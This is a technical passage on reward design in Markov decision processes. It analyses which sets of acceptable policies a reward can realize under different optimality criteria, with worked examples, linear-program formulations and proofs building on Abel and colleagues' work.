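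The all-state test involves neither the transition probabilities nor the discount factor. The start-state test depends on which transitions are possible, because these determine the states each policy can reach, but not on how likely they are. This helps to interpret an experiment in which Abel and colleagues estimated what fraction of randomly chosen acceptable sets a reward can realize, varying six properties of the environment or the set, including the discount factor. If acceptable policies must tie, changing the discount factor cannot change whether a set is realizable, although it does change the margins that a numerical solver has to detect.

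Abel and colleagues' default was a set of two policies in an environment with four states and three actions. The 81 policies form 3,240 pairs, of which 324 differ in exactly one state. If every policy reaches every state, only those 324 pairs, or 10%, pass the tests. Abel and colleagues also found that sets became harder to realize as their policies became less alike. This agrees with the tests, because two policies that differ in several states can't be the only optimal ones if every policy reaches every state.

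Both proofs need only two reward values, so two values are always enough for acceptable sets and rewards R(s, a). Abel and colleagues prove that a version of reward design is NP-hard when the reward can take only finitely many values, which means no polynomial-time method for it is known. Their proof concerns rankings of policies, with rewards that depend only on the next state.

### All 15 sets in the running example

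The four policies of the running example form 15 non-empty sets. If no reward can realize a set, the table lists the other policies that become optimal under any reward that makes every policy in the set optimal.

| Acceptable set | Start-state test | All-state test |
|---|---|---|
| {π11} | passes | passes |
| {π12} | passes | passes |
| {π21} | fails: π22 | passes |
| {π22} | fails: π21 | passes |
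| {π11, π12} | passes | passes |
| {π11, π21} | fails: π22 | passes |
| {π11, π22} | fails: π21 | fails: π12, π21 |
| {π12, π21} | fails: π22 | fails: π11, π22 |
| {π12, π22} | fails: π21 | passes |
| {π21, π22} | passes | passes |
| {π11, π12, π21} | fails: π22 | fails: π22 |
| {π11, π12, π22} | fails: π21 | fails: π21 |
| {π11, π21, π22} | passes | fails: π12 |
| {π12, π21, π22} | passes | fails: π11 |
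| all four | passes | passes |

Seven sets pass the start-state test and nine pass the all-state test. Five pass both and four pass neither. Four sets pass only the all-state test: {π21}, {π22}, {π11, π21} and {π12, π22}. Two pass only the start-state test: {π11, π21, π22} and {π12, π21, π22}. The all-state criterion therefore makes more sets realizable, but each criterion accepts some sets that the other rejects.

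In this environment, the start-state test requires only that a set contain both π21 and π22 or neither, because these two policies always tie from s0. The four sets that pass only the all-state test break this rule. The rule is also Miura's consistency condition, which is always necessary under the start-state criterion but sufficient here only because the environment is so small.

The two sets that pass only the start-state test fail the all-state test for a different reason. Consider {π11, π21, π22}, and let the reward be −1 for a2 in s1 and 0 for everything else.

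| Policy | Value from s0 | Value from s1 |
|---|---|---|
| π11 | 0 | 0 |
| π12 | −2/3 | −4/3 |
| π21 | 0 | 0 |
| π22 | 0 | −1 |

From s0, every policy except π12 earns 0, so the reward realizes {π11, π21, π22} under the start-state criterion. Under the all-state criterion, it realizes only {π11, π21}, because π22 loses 1 when it starts in s1. No other reward lets Alice forbid only π12 under the all-state criterion. If π11 and π22 are both optimal from every state, then a1 is a best action in s0 and a2 is a best action in s1, so π12, which combines those actions, is also optimal.

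### The two impossible tasks of Abel and colleagues

Abel and colleagues illustrate the limits of reward with two tasks in two-state environments. The first accepts only π21, as in the running example. The second accepts π12 and π21, the policies that take each action in exactly one state. They compare the second task to the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

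The first task is impossible only under the start-state criterion. It is a product set with one allowed action in each state, so it passes the all-state test, and the reward from the earlier sections realizes it under the all-state criterion.

The XOR task remains impossible. Its policies use both actions in each state but include only two of the four combinations, so the task fails the all-state test. In their proof, Abel and colleagues explain that a reward cannot make the best action in one state depend on which of several best actions the policy takes in the other. Alice wants this dependence, since she accepts a1 in s0 only with a2 in s1.

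They also state that the XOR task is impossible from s0 whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. The start-state test explains why. Suppose a reward makes π12 and π21 both optimal from s0. If π12 never reaches s1, its action there makes no difference, so π11 is optimal too. If π21 never reaches s1, π22 is optimal too. If both reach s1, both actions are best in both states, so all four policies are optimal. In the running example, π12 reaches s1 but π21 does not, so the start-state criterion adds only π22, while the all-state criterion adds both π11 and π22.

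Larger environments have similar tasks. Abel and colleagues give the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, which *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* also uses. The acceptable set contains four policies, one for each direction. Any reward that makes all four optimal from every cell also makes every other route optimal, including zigzags.

Miura shows that two rewards can realize the XOR task, which a single reward cannot, if acceptable policies need only meet a minimum value under each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first reward gives 1 for every use of a2 and has a minimum of 2. The second gives −1 for every use of a2 and has a minimum of −8. Together they require the discounted count of a2 uses to lie between 2 and 8. Policy π11 has a count of 0 and π22 has a count of 10, so both fail, while π12 and π21 fall within the limits. Miura proves that every consistent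 set of deterministic policies can be realized with some number of such rewards. The agent then has to learn to satisfy constraints instead of maximizing a single number.

### The everywhere-better criterion

Neither of these two tasks is possible under the everywhere-better criterion, the stricter alternative that Abel and colleagues set aside.

To compare the everywhere-better criterion with the other two, we still require acceptable policies to tie for the best value, but now from every state. A reward that meets this version of the criterion also realizes the set under the other two, so the set must pass both of their tests. Without ties, the criterion can be looser in some respects. For example, if every action leads to the other state, a reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 gives π22 a lower value than the other three policies from both states, although those three do not form a product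 set.

In the running example, passing both tests is also enough for a reward to realize the set. For each of the five sets that pass, the reward of 0 and −1 gives every unacceptable policy a value below 0 from both states. Passing both tests is not enough in general, as a short chain with states c0 and c1 shows. The agent starts in c0, and both actions lead to c1 from either state, so the agent never returns to c0. Policy labels again list the action in c0 first.

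Every policy reaches both states, so the start-state and all-state tests agree, and nine of the 15 sets pass both. But from c1, only the action in c1 affects a policy's value, so π11 and π21 tie from c1 under every reward, as do π12 and π22. Under the everywhere-better criterion, an acceptable set must therefore contain both policies of each pair or neither. This leaves {π11, π21}, {π12, π22} and the set of all four, and the reward of 0 and −1 realizes each of them. The criterion rules out six sets that pass the other two tests.

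One of the six is {π11}. An ordinary reward of 0 for a1 and −1 for a2 makes π11 the only policy that is optimal from c0 and the only one that is optimal from every state. {π11} fails the everywhere-better criterion because π21 is just as good once the agent has left c0. A setup step at the start of a task would cause the same problem.

### When Alice still needs a program

Both tests assume that Alice can set every number R(s, a) separately. If she can't, a policy set must still pass the relevant test for a suitable reward to exist, but passing no longer guarantees that one does.

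#### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the reward in the running example may depend on the state but not on the action. Both actions in s1 then have the same reward and lead to s0, so from either state π11 has the same value as π12, and π21 has the same value as π22. The optimal policies are π11 and π12 if s1 has the higher reward, π21 and π22 if s0 does, and all four if the rewards are equal. Under both criteria, these are now the only three realizable sets.

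Lazzati and Metelli analyse another environment of this kind, with two states in which the agent can either stay or switch to the other. Suppose Alice wants the agent always to switch. Switching out of a state is optimal only if the other state is worth at least as much. This must hold for both states, so they must have equal value and therefore equal reward. But then staying is just as good, and every policy is optimal. With unrestricted rewards, Alice could reward switching directly.

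The restriction is most severe when the discount factor is zero, a case that *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions. Only the reward of the current state then counts, and the agent can't influence it, so all policies are optimal.

#### One reward for several environments

Sometimes Alice needs a single reward that works in several environments with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove that such a reward may not exist even when the policy set is realizable in each environment separately. In their example, the agent moves at random from the start state to one of two other states, and Alice wants a1 in one and a2 in the other. In the first environment, a1 keeps the agent where it is and a2 moves it to the other of these two states. In the second, the effects are swapped. The two environments therefore require the higher reward to be in different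 states.

The example depends on rewards that ignore the action. If Alice can assign 0 to the actions she wants and −1 to the others, one reward works in both environments. Under the all-state criterion, this always holds if she wants the same set in every environment, because that reward realizes a product set whatever the transitions are.

Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards R(s, a). Under the start-state criterion they are right, as the set {π11, π21, π22} shows. Take the running example as the first environment. The second is its mirror image: the agent starts in s1, where a1 stays and a2 leads to s0, and both actions in s0 lead to s1. The set passes the start-state test in both. The first environment requires

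2R(s0, a1) + R(s1, a1) = 3R(s0, a2) and R(s1, a1) > R(s1, a2),

and the second requires

2R(s1, a2) + R(s0, a2) = 3R(s1, a1) and R(s0, a2) > R(s0, a1).

Since R(s0, a1) is smaller than R(s0, a2), the first equation holds only if R(s1, a1) is larger than R(s0, a2). Since R(s1, a2) is smaller than R(s1, a1), the second equation holds only if R(s0, a2) is larger than R(s1, a1). No reward satisfies both equations. The start-state test covers one environment at a time, so it cannot detect this conflict. A linear program can detect it. Abel and colleagues point out that Alice only has to put the constraints from all the environments into one program.

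#### The smallest change to an existing reward

Alice may already have a reward and want to change it as little as possible. She can use the tests to check whether a suitable reward exists, but the reward they produce doesn't take her current one into account. Suppose her current reward is the one from the earlier sections (1 for a2 in s0 and a1 in s1, 0 otherwise), and she now wants π11 to be the only optimal policy. Switching to the reward of 0 and −1 would change three of the four numbers, by a total of 4. But π11 is currently worth 2/3 from s0 and π21 is worth 2R(s0, a2), so she only needs to lower R(s0, a2) from 1 to just below 1/3, a change of slightly more than 2/3. A total change of 2/3 or less would not work, because each unit of change closes the gap of 4/3 between the two policies by at most 2. In a larger environment, she would need a linear program to find the smallest change.

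## Writing the linear program for the start-state criterion

Under the start-state criterion, every constraint that an acceptable set places on the reward is linear, because a policy's start value is the dot product of its visitation vector and the reward. Abel and colleagues combine these constraints in Algorithm 1. Given an environment and an acceptable set, it returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists, provided the designer limits the size of the reward. But it needs a full list of the acceptable policies, which can be enormous under this criterion. A linear program with one extra variable per state gives the same result without the list.

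### Algorithm 1 line by line

Line 1 computes the fringe, the set of unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. If Alice accepts only π11 in the running example, the fringe consists of π12 and π21. Policy π22 differs from π11 in both states, so the algorithm never examines it.

Lines 2 to 5 compute the visitation vector of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy. Each vector requires solving |S| linear equations, one per state, like those that gave x = 4/3 and y = 2/3 for π11. The pseudocode comments refer to state visits, but if the reward can depend on the action, the vector needs an entry for every state-action pair.

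Lines 6 to 8 make the acceptable policies tie. The algorithm picks one of them, g, as a reference and adds an equation for every other acceptable policy h:

ρ^g · R = ρ^h · R.

Lines 9 to 11 add an inequality for every fringe policy f:

ρ^f · R + ε ≤ ρ^g · R.

Line 12 passes the constraints to a solver, which finds the reward R and margin ε that maximize ε. If the largest ε is positive, the algorithm returns R. Otherwise it returns ⊥, meaning that no reward realizes the set. The algorithm maximizes ε because a linear program can't contain strict inequalities, and some reward puts all the fringe policies strictly below the acceptable ones exactly when the largest ε is positive.

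For {π11} there are no equations, and the two inequalities are the earlier ones with a margin added:

2/3 R(s1, a1) − 2/3 R(s1, a2) ≥ ε (against π12),

4/3 R(s0, a1) + 2/3 R(s1, a1) − 2R(s0, a2) ≥ ε (against π21).

For {π21}, the fringe contains π22, which has the same visitation vector as π21. The inequality comparing the two policies therefore reduces to ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm returns ⊥, as the start-state test predicts.

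### Bounding the reward

The printed program sets no limit on the reward. Tripling a reward that satisfies the constraints with a margin of 2/3 raises the margin to 2, and larger multiples raise it without limit. So whenever a suitable reward exists, ε has no maximum, and a solver will typically report that the problem is unbounded instead of returning a reward. If no suitable reward exists, the maximum is 0, which the all-zero reward attains. Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on hundreds of random acceptable sets, so their code presumably limits the reward somewhere.

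The simplest fix is to require −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 0 for every pair. This does not rule out any acceptable set. Adding a constant k to every reward adds k/(1 − γ) to every policy's value, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies all values by that number. Neither change affects which policies are optimal, so Alice can take any suitable reward, shift it until its highest entry is 0, and shrink it until its lowest entry is at least −1. Other ranges also work, and *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses −1 to 1 in a related program for the all-state criterion. Doubling the width of the range doubles the largest possible margin.

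With the bound in place, the largest margin for {π11} is 2/3. The two rewards in s1 can differ by at most 1, so the inequality against π12 limits the margin to 2/3. A reward of 0 for a1 and −1 for a2 achieves this margin.

If Alice accepts every policy, the fringe is empty, so ε is unbounded even when the rewards are bounded. The reward bounds keep all start values between −1/(1 − γ) and 0, so she can add the constraint ε ≤ 1/(1 − γ) without excluding any reward function. In the running example this cap is 2. The set {π21, π22} reaches it with a reward of 0 for a2 in s0 and −1 for everything else, which gives both policies a start value of 0 and the other two −2.

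The whole program is then:

maximize ε, subject to

- ρ^g · R = ρ^h · R for every other acceptable policy h,
- ρ^f · R + ε ≤ ρ^g · R for every fringe policy f,
- −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 0 for every state and action,
- ε ≤ 1/(1 − γ).

### Why comparing with the fringe is enough

The definition of realization compares acceptable policies with all unacceptable ones, but the program only checks those in the fringe. With four states, three actions and a single acceptable policy, the fringe contains only 8 of the 80 unacceptable policies. The program can't miss a suitable reward, because it drops constraints and adds none that matter. Lemma B.1 of Abel and colleagues shows that it also can't accept a reward under which an unacceptable policy outside the fringe does as well as the acceptable ones.

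#### What one switch does to the start value

The proof relies on policy improvement. If the Q-value Q^π(x, a) of an action a in state x exceeds V^π(x), Alice can change π to always take a in x. Mansour and Singh (2013), in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, state the standard results that such a switch raises the value from at least one state without lowering it from any other, and that any policy that is suboptimal from some state has such a switch. Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, gives the same guarantee for switching several states at once.

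Neither guarantee says that the start value rises. To see when it does, we need the general form of the loss identity, which compares any two policies σ and π:

V^σ(s0) − V^π(s0) = Σ ρ^σ(s) [Q^π(s, σ(s)) − V^π(s)], summed over all states s.

The earlier proof also works with V^π in place of v*. If σ differs from π only in x, the brackets for all other states are zero, so the change in start value is the discounted number of visits to x times the advantage of the new action there. An improving switch therefore raises the start value if the agent reaches x from s0, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

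#### A path that never loses value

Let π* be a policy that is optimal from every state under the reward the program returned. We can turn any other policy π into π* by replacing π's actions with those of π* one state at a time, in an order that never lowers the value from any state.

If π is suboptimal from some state, then the identity from that state, with π* as σ, has a positive left side, so at least one bracket on the right is positive. In that bracket's state, π* takes a different action from π, and copying that action is an improving switch. If π is already optimal from every state, then Q^π equals Q* and both policies take only best actions, so copying any action of π* leaves every value unchanged. Each copy removes one difference between the policies, so the path has at most |S| steps. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses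 a similar induction on the number of differing states.

#### The proof

Suppose the program returns a reward with a positive ε.

If π* were unacceptable, the path to it from any acceptable policy would have to leave the acceptable set at some step, and the policy reached by that step would be in the fringe. Its start value would be at least as high as that of the acceptable policy just before it. But the program requires every fringe policy to have a start value at least ε lower than that of the acceptable policies. So π* is acceptable, and since all acceptable policies have the same start value, they are all optimal from s0.

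The path from any unacceptable policy to π* must enter the acceptable set at some step, because we now know that π* is acceptable. The last policy before the first entry is in the fringe. The start value does not fall along the path to this fringe policy, so the unacceptable policy's start value is no higher than the fringe policy's, which is at least ε below those of the acceptable policies. The margin therefore holds against every unacceptable policy, including those the program never compared.

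#### Improvements that the start value does not register

Abel and colleagues build their proof from strict improvements and treat a policy that improves on an acceptable one as strictly better. The linear program measures only start-state values, so whether the policy is strictly better needs checking when it improves only at other states.

The set {π11} provides such a case. Let a1 earn 0 and a2 earn −1 in both states. Policy π22, which no constraint in the program compares with π11, is worth −2 from both states. One path from π22 to π11 begins by switching s1 to a1, which gives π21. This raises the value at s1 from −2 to −1, but the start value stays at −2 because neither policy ever leaves s0. Switching s0 to a1 then raises the start value from −2 to 0. The argument still works even though the first switch doesn't raise the start value, because π22 is worth no more than π21 from s0 and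 the program's constraints already place π21 below π11.

The proof also holds if a step out of the acceptable set leaves the start value unchanged. Suppose the reward is 1 for a2 in s0, 1 for a1 in s1 and 0 otherwise, and Alice accepts only π22. Switching the action in s1 to a1 gives π21, and the start value stays at 2. But π21 is in the fringe, so the program requires its start value to be lower by ε. The tie violates this constraint, so the program rules out this reward. For steps into or out of the acceptable set, the proof needs only that the start value never falls, and the fringe constraint provides the strict gap.

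Ties between optimal policies cause a second problem in the printed proof. A sequence of strict improvements ends at an optimal policy, but possibly not the intended one, and an unacceptable policy that is already optimal from every state has no strict improvement. The path above avoids both problems by allowing steps that leave all values unchanged, so the lemma is correct as stated.

#### The version without ties

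The proof also covers the looser version of realization, which does not require acceptable policies to tie. Abel and Ho (2026) restate the framework in this form in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, still using start-state values. The only change to both halves of the argument is that acceptable policies no longer all have to be optimal.

Without ties, a single reference policy is no longer enough. Comparing every acceptable policy with every fringe policy would work, but the number of inequalities would grow with the square of the size of the acceptable set. Alice can avoid this by adding a threshold c as another unknown. She requires ρ^g · R ≥ c + ε for each acceptable policy and ρ^f · R ≤ c for each fringe policy. The reward and the threshold define a flat surface that separates the two groups' visitation vectors. Miura points out that such a surface can separate the acceptable vectors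 from the unacceptable ones exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable vectors is also a weighted average of the unacceptable ones.

### The number of constraints

A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, since Alice can change the action in any of the |S| states to any of the |A| − 1 others. The fringe therefore has at most |S|(|A| − 1) times as many policies as the acceptable set. Abel and colleagues print a bound of |A| times, which is too small. In their default environment of four states and three actions, a single acceptable policy has 8 fringe policies, but the printed bound allows only 3. Their conclusion that the method runs in polynomial time still holds, because the corrected bound is also polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2022) repeats the theorem without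 the algorithm or its proof, so it omits the bound.

The polynomial-time guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the acceptable policies are part of the input. No reward can separate policies that differ only in states they never reach, so a realizable set must contain every such variant of each acceptable policy.

In an environment with 10 states and 3 actions, suppose the target policy reaches 4 of the states and Alice cares only about the actions in those 4. The other 6 states can each have any of the 3 actions, so the acceptable set has 3⁶ = 729 policies. Algorithm 1 then adds 728 equations, all of which reduce to 0 = 0 once she collects the terms. Each acceptable policy has 20 neighbours. Of these, 12 differ in an unreached state, so they are also acceptable, and the other 8 differ in a reached state and belong to the fringe. No two acceptable policies share a fringe neighbour here,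 so there are 729 × 8 = 5,832 inequalities. That is still a tenth of the number she would need if she compared against all 58,320 unacceptable policies. But with 30 states and a target that still reaches only 4, the acceptable set would have about 2.5 trillion policies.

Alice can't avoid this by listing only the target policy. Its 12 variants would then count as fringe policies, each would force ε ≤ 0, and the algorithm would return ⊥. She also can't drop those 12 rows and keep only the 8 neighbours that differ in a reached state, because the shortened program could accept a reward under which another policy earns more than the target. This happens with the earlier reward of 1 for a2 in s0 and 10 for a1 in s1 when π22 is the target. The only neighbour that differs in a reached state is π12, which earns less than π22, so the program would accept the reward even though π11 earns more.

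Removing duplicate vectors helps only in part. The 729 acceptable policies all have the same vector, but a fringe policy may leave the target's usual states and enter the other 6. Its actions there then affect its value, so a single deviation can still produce hundreds of different vectors.

### One value variable per state

The unreached states matter only for how much reward the agent could get by going there. The program can represent this with one unknown V(s) per state instead of one inequality for every policy the agent could follow there. Banihashem and colleagues use constraints of this form in an appendix to change an existing reward so that an agent adopts a target policy.

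Let π be the target policy, and write q(s, a) for R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′. The unknowns are the rewards, the values V(s) and a margin δ. The program is:

maximize δ, subject to

- V(s) = q(s, π(s)) in every state that π reaches,
- V(s) ≥ q(s, a) + δ in every state that π reaches, for every action a other than π(s),
- V(s) ≥ q(s, a) in every other state, for every action a,
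- −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 0 for every state and action,
- δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ).

Although both the rewards and the values are unknown, the program never multiplies one by the other, so every constraint is linear.

In the running example, take π21 as the target, so that the acceptable set is {π21, π22}. The target reaches only s0, and the constraints are

V(s0) = R(s0, a2) + 0.5 V(s0),

V(s0) ≥ R(s0, a1) + 0.5 V(s1) + δ,

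V(s1) ≥ R(s1, a1) + 0.5 V(s0),

V(s1) ≥ R(s1, a2) + 0.5 V(s0).

The equation gives V(s0) = 2R(s0, a2). The last two lines make V(s1) at least as large as the better of the two actions in s1. Substituting the smallest V(s1) they allow leaves

3R(s0, a2) ≥ 2R(s0, a1) + the larger of R(s1, a1) and R(s1, a2) + 2δ.

With δ = 0, this is the condition for the expert π21 that followed from Lazzati and colleagues' definition. Algorithm 1 expresses "the larger of" by writing one inequality for π11 and another for π12. With six unreached states and three actions in each, Algorithm 1 may need 729 inequalities for a single deviation, while the value variables need only 18 for all deviations.

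#### Why the program is exact

A reward satisfies these constraints with some positive δ exactly when it realizes the set of policies that agree with π in every state π reaches.

Suppose first that the reward realizes the set, and let V be v*, the highest achievable values. Then no action in a state s has a q-value above V(s). By the loss identity, π takes a best action in every state it reaches, which gives the equations. We still need a positive margin δ. Suppose another action a were equally good in some state x that π reaches. Then a policy could take a in x, copy π in the other states π reaches, and take a best action everywhere else. This policy would be optimal from every state but disagree with π in x, which contradicts the assumption that the reward realizes the set. So every other action in a reached state is strictly worse, and δ can be the smallest of these finitely many gaps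 in q-value, or the cap if there are none.

Now suppose the constraints hold with a positive δ. V may differ from v* in some states, but it is never below v*. The constraints ensure that V(s) is at least the best q-value in every state, so applying the update from the first section to V cannot raise any value. Repeating the update never raises a value either, and the values converge to v*.

In the states that π reaches, V equals v*. From such a state, π moves only to other states it reaches, so the equations are the value recursion for π, and their only solution is V^π. Since V^π ≤ v* ≤ V, all three are equal in these states. In particular, π is optimal from s0, and so is every policy that agrees with π in the states π reaches.

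Finally, let σ be a policy that disagrees with π in some state that π reaches. Starting from s0, σ moves exactly as π does until it meets a state where they disagree. It must meet one, since otherwise it would reach all the states that π reaches, including those where they disagree. Let y be such a state. Because V is at least v* everywhere and equal to it in y,

Q*(y, σ(y)) ≤ q(y, σ(y)) ≤ V(y) − δ = v*(y) − δ.

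So σ loses at least δ each time it visits y. By the loss identity, its start value falls short of the optimum by at least δ times its discounted visits to y, so σ is not optimal from s0.

By the same argument, unreached states need only inequalities. The solver may set V too high at these states, but this makes leaving the target's path look more attractive than it is, so it can only shrink the margin. Banihashem and colleagues prove the same fact in another form, showing that if a reward satisfies their constraints with some values, it also satisfies them with the true optimal values.

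#### Size and margin

The program has one row for each state-action pair. In the 10-state case that is 30 rows: 4 equations for the target's actions, 8 margins against the other actions in those states, and 18 inequalities for the unreached states. The 41 unknowns are 30 rewards, 10 values and δ. Algorithm 1 needs 6,560 rows for the same task. With 30 states, this program has 90 rows. Alice only has to specify the target's actions in the states the target reaches.

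Algorithm 1 maximizes ε, a gap between start values, while the other program maximizes δ, the value lost by one wrong action. For {π21, π22}, the best δ is 3/2 and the best ε is 2. ε is larger because π11 and π12 take the wrong action in s0 repeatedly, with a discounted count of 4/3, and 4/3 × 3/2 = 2. To guarantee a particular ε, Alice can follow Banihashem and colleagues and give each wrong action its own required margin. That margin is ε divided by the fewest discounted visits a policy can make to the state when it takes the wrong action there and follows the target in the other states the target reaches.

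#### Several allowed actions

The same program works for any set that passes the start-state test, even if acceptable policies take different actions in the states they reach. In every state that at least one acceptable policy reaches, Alice writes an equation for each action the test allows and a margin against each other action. She keeps the plain inequalities in the remaining states.

The proof needs only small changes. A policy that uses only allowed actions never leaves the states with equations, so V is its value there and it is optimal from s0. Any unacceptable policy reaches one of these states and takes a disallowed action there, losing at least δ in value. Conversely, for each of these states and each action allowed there, some acceptable policy reaches the state and takes the action, so every allowed action must be optimal.

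For {π11, π21, π22}, both actions are allowed in s0 but only a1 is allowed in s1. This gives three equations and one margin, and the largest δ is 1. The reward that realized the set earlier, −1 for a2 in s1 and 0 for everything else, attains this maximum.

Alice should run the start-state test before writing this kind of program. The program uses only the allowed actions, so if her list fails the test, as {π11, π22} does, it may return a reward for a larger set than the one she listed.

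#### Staying close to an existing reward

Alice can also use both programs to find the smallest change to a reward she already has. She fixes the margin, drops the bounds on the reward, and minimizes the total change. This total is a sum of absolute values, which are not linear, so she adds an unknown u(s, a) for each pair, requires it to be at least both R(s, a) minus the old reward and the old reward minus R(s, a), and minimizes the sum of the u's.

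In the earlier example, Alice made π11 the only optimal policy by lowering R(s0, a2) from 1 to just below 1/3. If she also requires a start-value margin of 0.1, the program lowers that reward to about 0.283.

Banihashem and colleagues measure the change by straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so their objective is no longer linear, although the constraints still are. They show that their method keeps every policy that departs from the target in a reached state at least ε below the optimum. Its change exceeds the smallest possible change by at most the length of the vector of required margins.

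The problem becomes much harder if Alice doesn't fix the target in advance. Suppose she marks some actions as admissible and wants the smallest reward change after which every nearly optimal policy uses only admissible actions in the states it reaches. Not all admissible policies have to be optimal, so solving the problem also involves choosing which of them to favour, and there may be exponentially many. Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, as is approximating it to within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The linear programs above avoid this difficulty because Alice has already decided which actions must be optimal.

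## Writing the linear program for the all-state criterion

Under the all-state criterion, an unacceptable policy must fall short of the best value in at least one state. A linear program cannot express "in this state or in that one", because all its constraints must hold at once. Alice can avoid this problem by using only the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. If a neighbour is worse than the target from any state, it is worse from the state where the two differ, so Alice can put the inequality there. She needs no inequalities for policies that differ from the target in several states.

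### The condition for one target policy

Suppose Alice wants π to be optimal from every state. Taking another action a once in state s and following π afterwards is worth Q^π(s, a), while following π throughout is worth V^π(s). The condition is

V^π(s) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and every action a other than π(s).

This gives |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities, one for each neighbour of π. Ng and Russell published the condition in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state, as Komanduru and Honorio (2019) report in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

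To see that the condition is necessary, suppose some action a in state x has Q^π(x, a) > V^π(x). Let π′ be the neighbour that always takes a in x. The general loss identity, with x as the start state, gives

V^π′(x) − V^π(x) = (discounted visits of π′ to x) · [Q^π(x, a) − V^π(x)].

The agent starts in x, so it visits x at least once and the right side is positive. The neighbour is therefore better than π from x, so π is not optimal there.

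The condition is sufficient. Let σ be any policy, however many of π's actions it changes, and let s be any start state. By the same identity, V^σ(s) − V^π(s) is the sum over states x of σ's visits to x times the difference Q^π(x, σ(x)) − V^π(x). If σ were better than π from s, at least one of these differences would be positive, and changing π's action in that state alone would improve π. The condition rules out every such change, so no policy is better than π from any start state.

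For π to be the only optimal policy, every inequality must be strict. Suppose each holds with a margin δ > 0, and σ differs from π in state x. Starting from x, σ loses at least δ relative to π on its first step and cannot recover any of it later, so its value from x is at least δ below π's. Conversely, if some inequality holds with equality, the corresponding neighbour has the same value as π from every state. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this equivalence between strictness and uniqueness. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that strictness implies uniqueness in tasks with a fixed number of steps.

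### The matrix form

V^π also depends on the reward, so Alice has to write it out before she can give the inequalities to a solver. Let R_π be the column of rewards R(s, π(s)), and let P_π be the matrix whose row s contains the transition probabilities from s under π. The value recursion then reads V^π = R_π + γP_πV^π, which gives

V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R_π,

where I is the identity matrix. The entry of the inverse in row s and column s′ is the discounted number of visits to s′ when π starts in s. The start-state program uses only the row for s0, and the all-state program uses all of them.

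Define R_a and P_a in the same way for the policy that takes a everywhere. The condition becomes

R_π − R_a + γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R_π ≥ 0 for every action a,

with one row per state. Rows in which a is the target's own action reduce to 0 ≥ 0, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1). The matrices contain only known numbers, so each row is linear in the rewards.

For π21 in the running example, both rows of P_π are (1, 0), because the agent moves to s0 from either state. The inverse has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), so V(s0) = 2R(s0, a2) and V(s1) = R(s0, a2) + R(s1, a1). The two inequalities are

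3/2 R(s0, a2) − R(s0, a1) − 1/2 R(s1, a1) ≥ 0 (for a1 in s0),

R(s1, a1) − R(s1, a2) ≥ 0 (for a2 in s1).

They match the conditions given earlier for an expert who follows π21 and is optimal from every state.

If the reward depends only on the state, R_π and R_a are equal and cancel. Dividing by γ leaves (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, the form that Komanduru and Honorio give. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) interprets the entries of P_a(I − γP_π)⁻¹R as Q-values. The exact Q-value is the current state's reward plus γ times this entry, but neither difference changes the ranking of actions within a state.

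In the running example, the row for s1 is then all zeros, because both actions in s1 lead to s0. No state-only reward can make that row's inequality strict. Komanduru and Honorio exclude such cases by assuming that no row is zero.

Alice needs every inequality in the list when she is free to set every R(s, a). The reward of each non-target action appears in exactly one inequality, so raising it far enough violates that inequality without affecting the others. If the rewards are restricted, some inequalities can become redundant. In an example from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018), two weights determine the reward, and two of the inequalities imply all the rest.

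### What to maximize

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every weak inequality but makes all policies optimal, so Alice again needs a margin and bounds on the reward. The simplest program maximizes δ subject to

V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a) ≥ δ for every state s and every action a other than π(s),

with −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 0 for every pair.

If every state has at least two actions, the largest δ is always 1. Let x be the state with the lowest value under π. Any other action in x earns at least −1 and leads to states whose values are at least V^π(x), so its Q-value is at least −1 + γV^π(x). The gap between V^π(x) and this Q-value is at most 1 + (1 − γ)V^π(x), which cannot exceed 1 because no value is positive. The earlier reward of 0 for the target's actions and −1 for all others attains this maximum. For a single target, Alice therefore needs a solver only if she restricts the reward further or wants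 to stay close to an existing one.

Ng and Russell chose a different objective. According to Komanduru and Honorio, it sums the gap between the target's action and the next best one over all states, then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This penalty favours rewards with many zeros. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) builds on the same formulation.

A large sum does not guarantee that every gap is positive, however. Take π21 as the target, apply this objective to rewards R(s, a) between −1 and 1, and set λ to 1.2. The sum of the two gaps is

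3/2 R(s0, a2) − R(s0, a1) + 1/2 R(s1, a1) − R(s1, a2).

Only R(s0, a2) adds more to this sum per unit than the 1.2 that the objective subtracts. The best reward is therefore 1 for a2 in s0 and 0 for everything else. This reward leaves a gap of zero in s1, so π22 is also optimal from every state and the reward does not realize {π21}. It may still be acceptable in inverse reinforcement learning, where the expert's policy only has to be one of the optimal policies.

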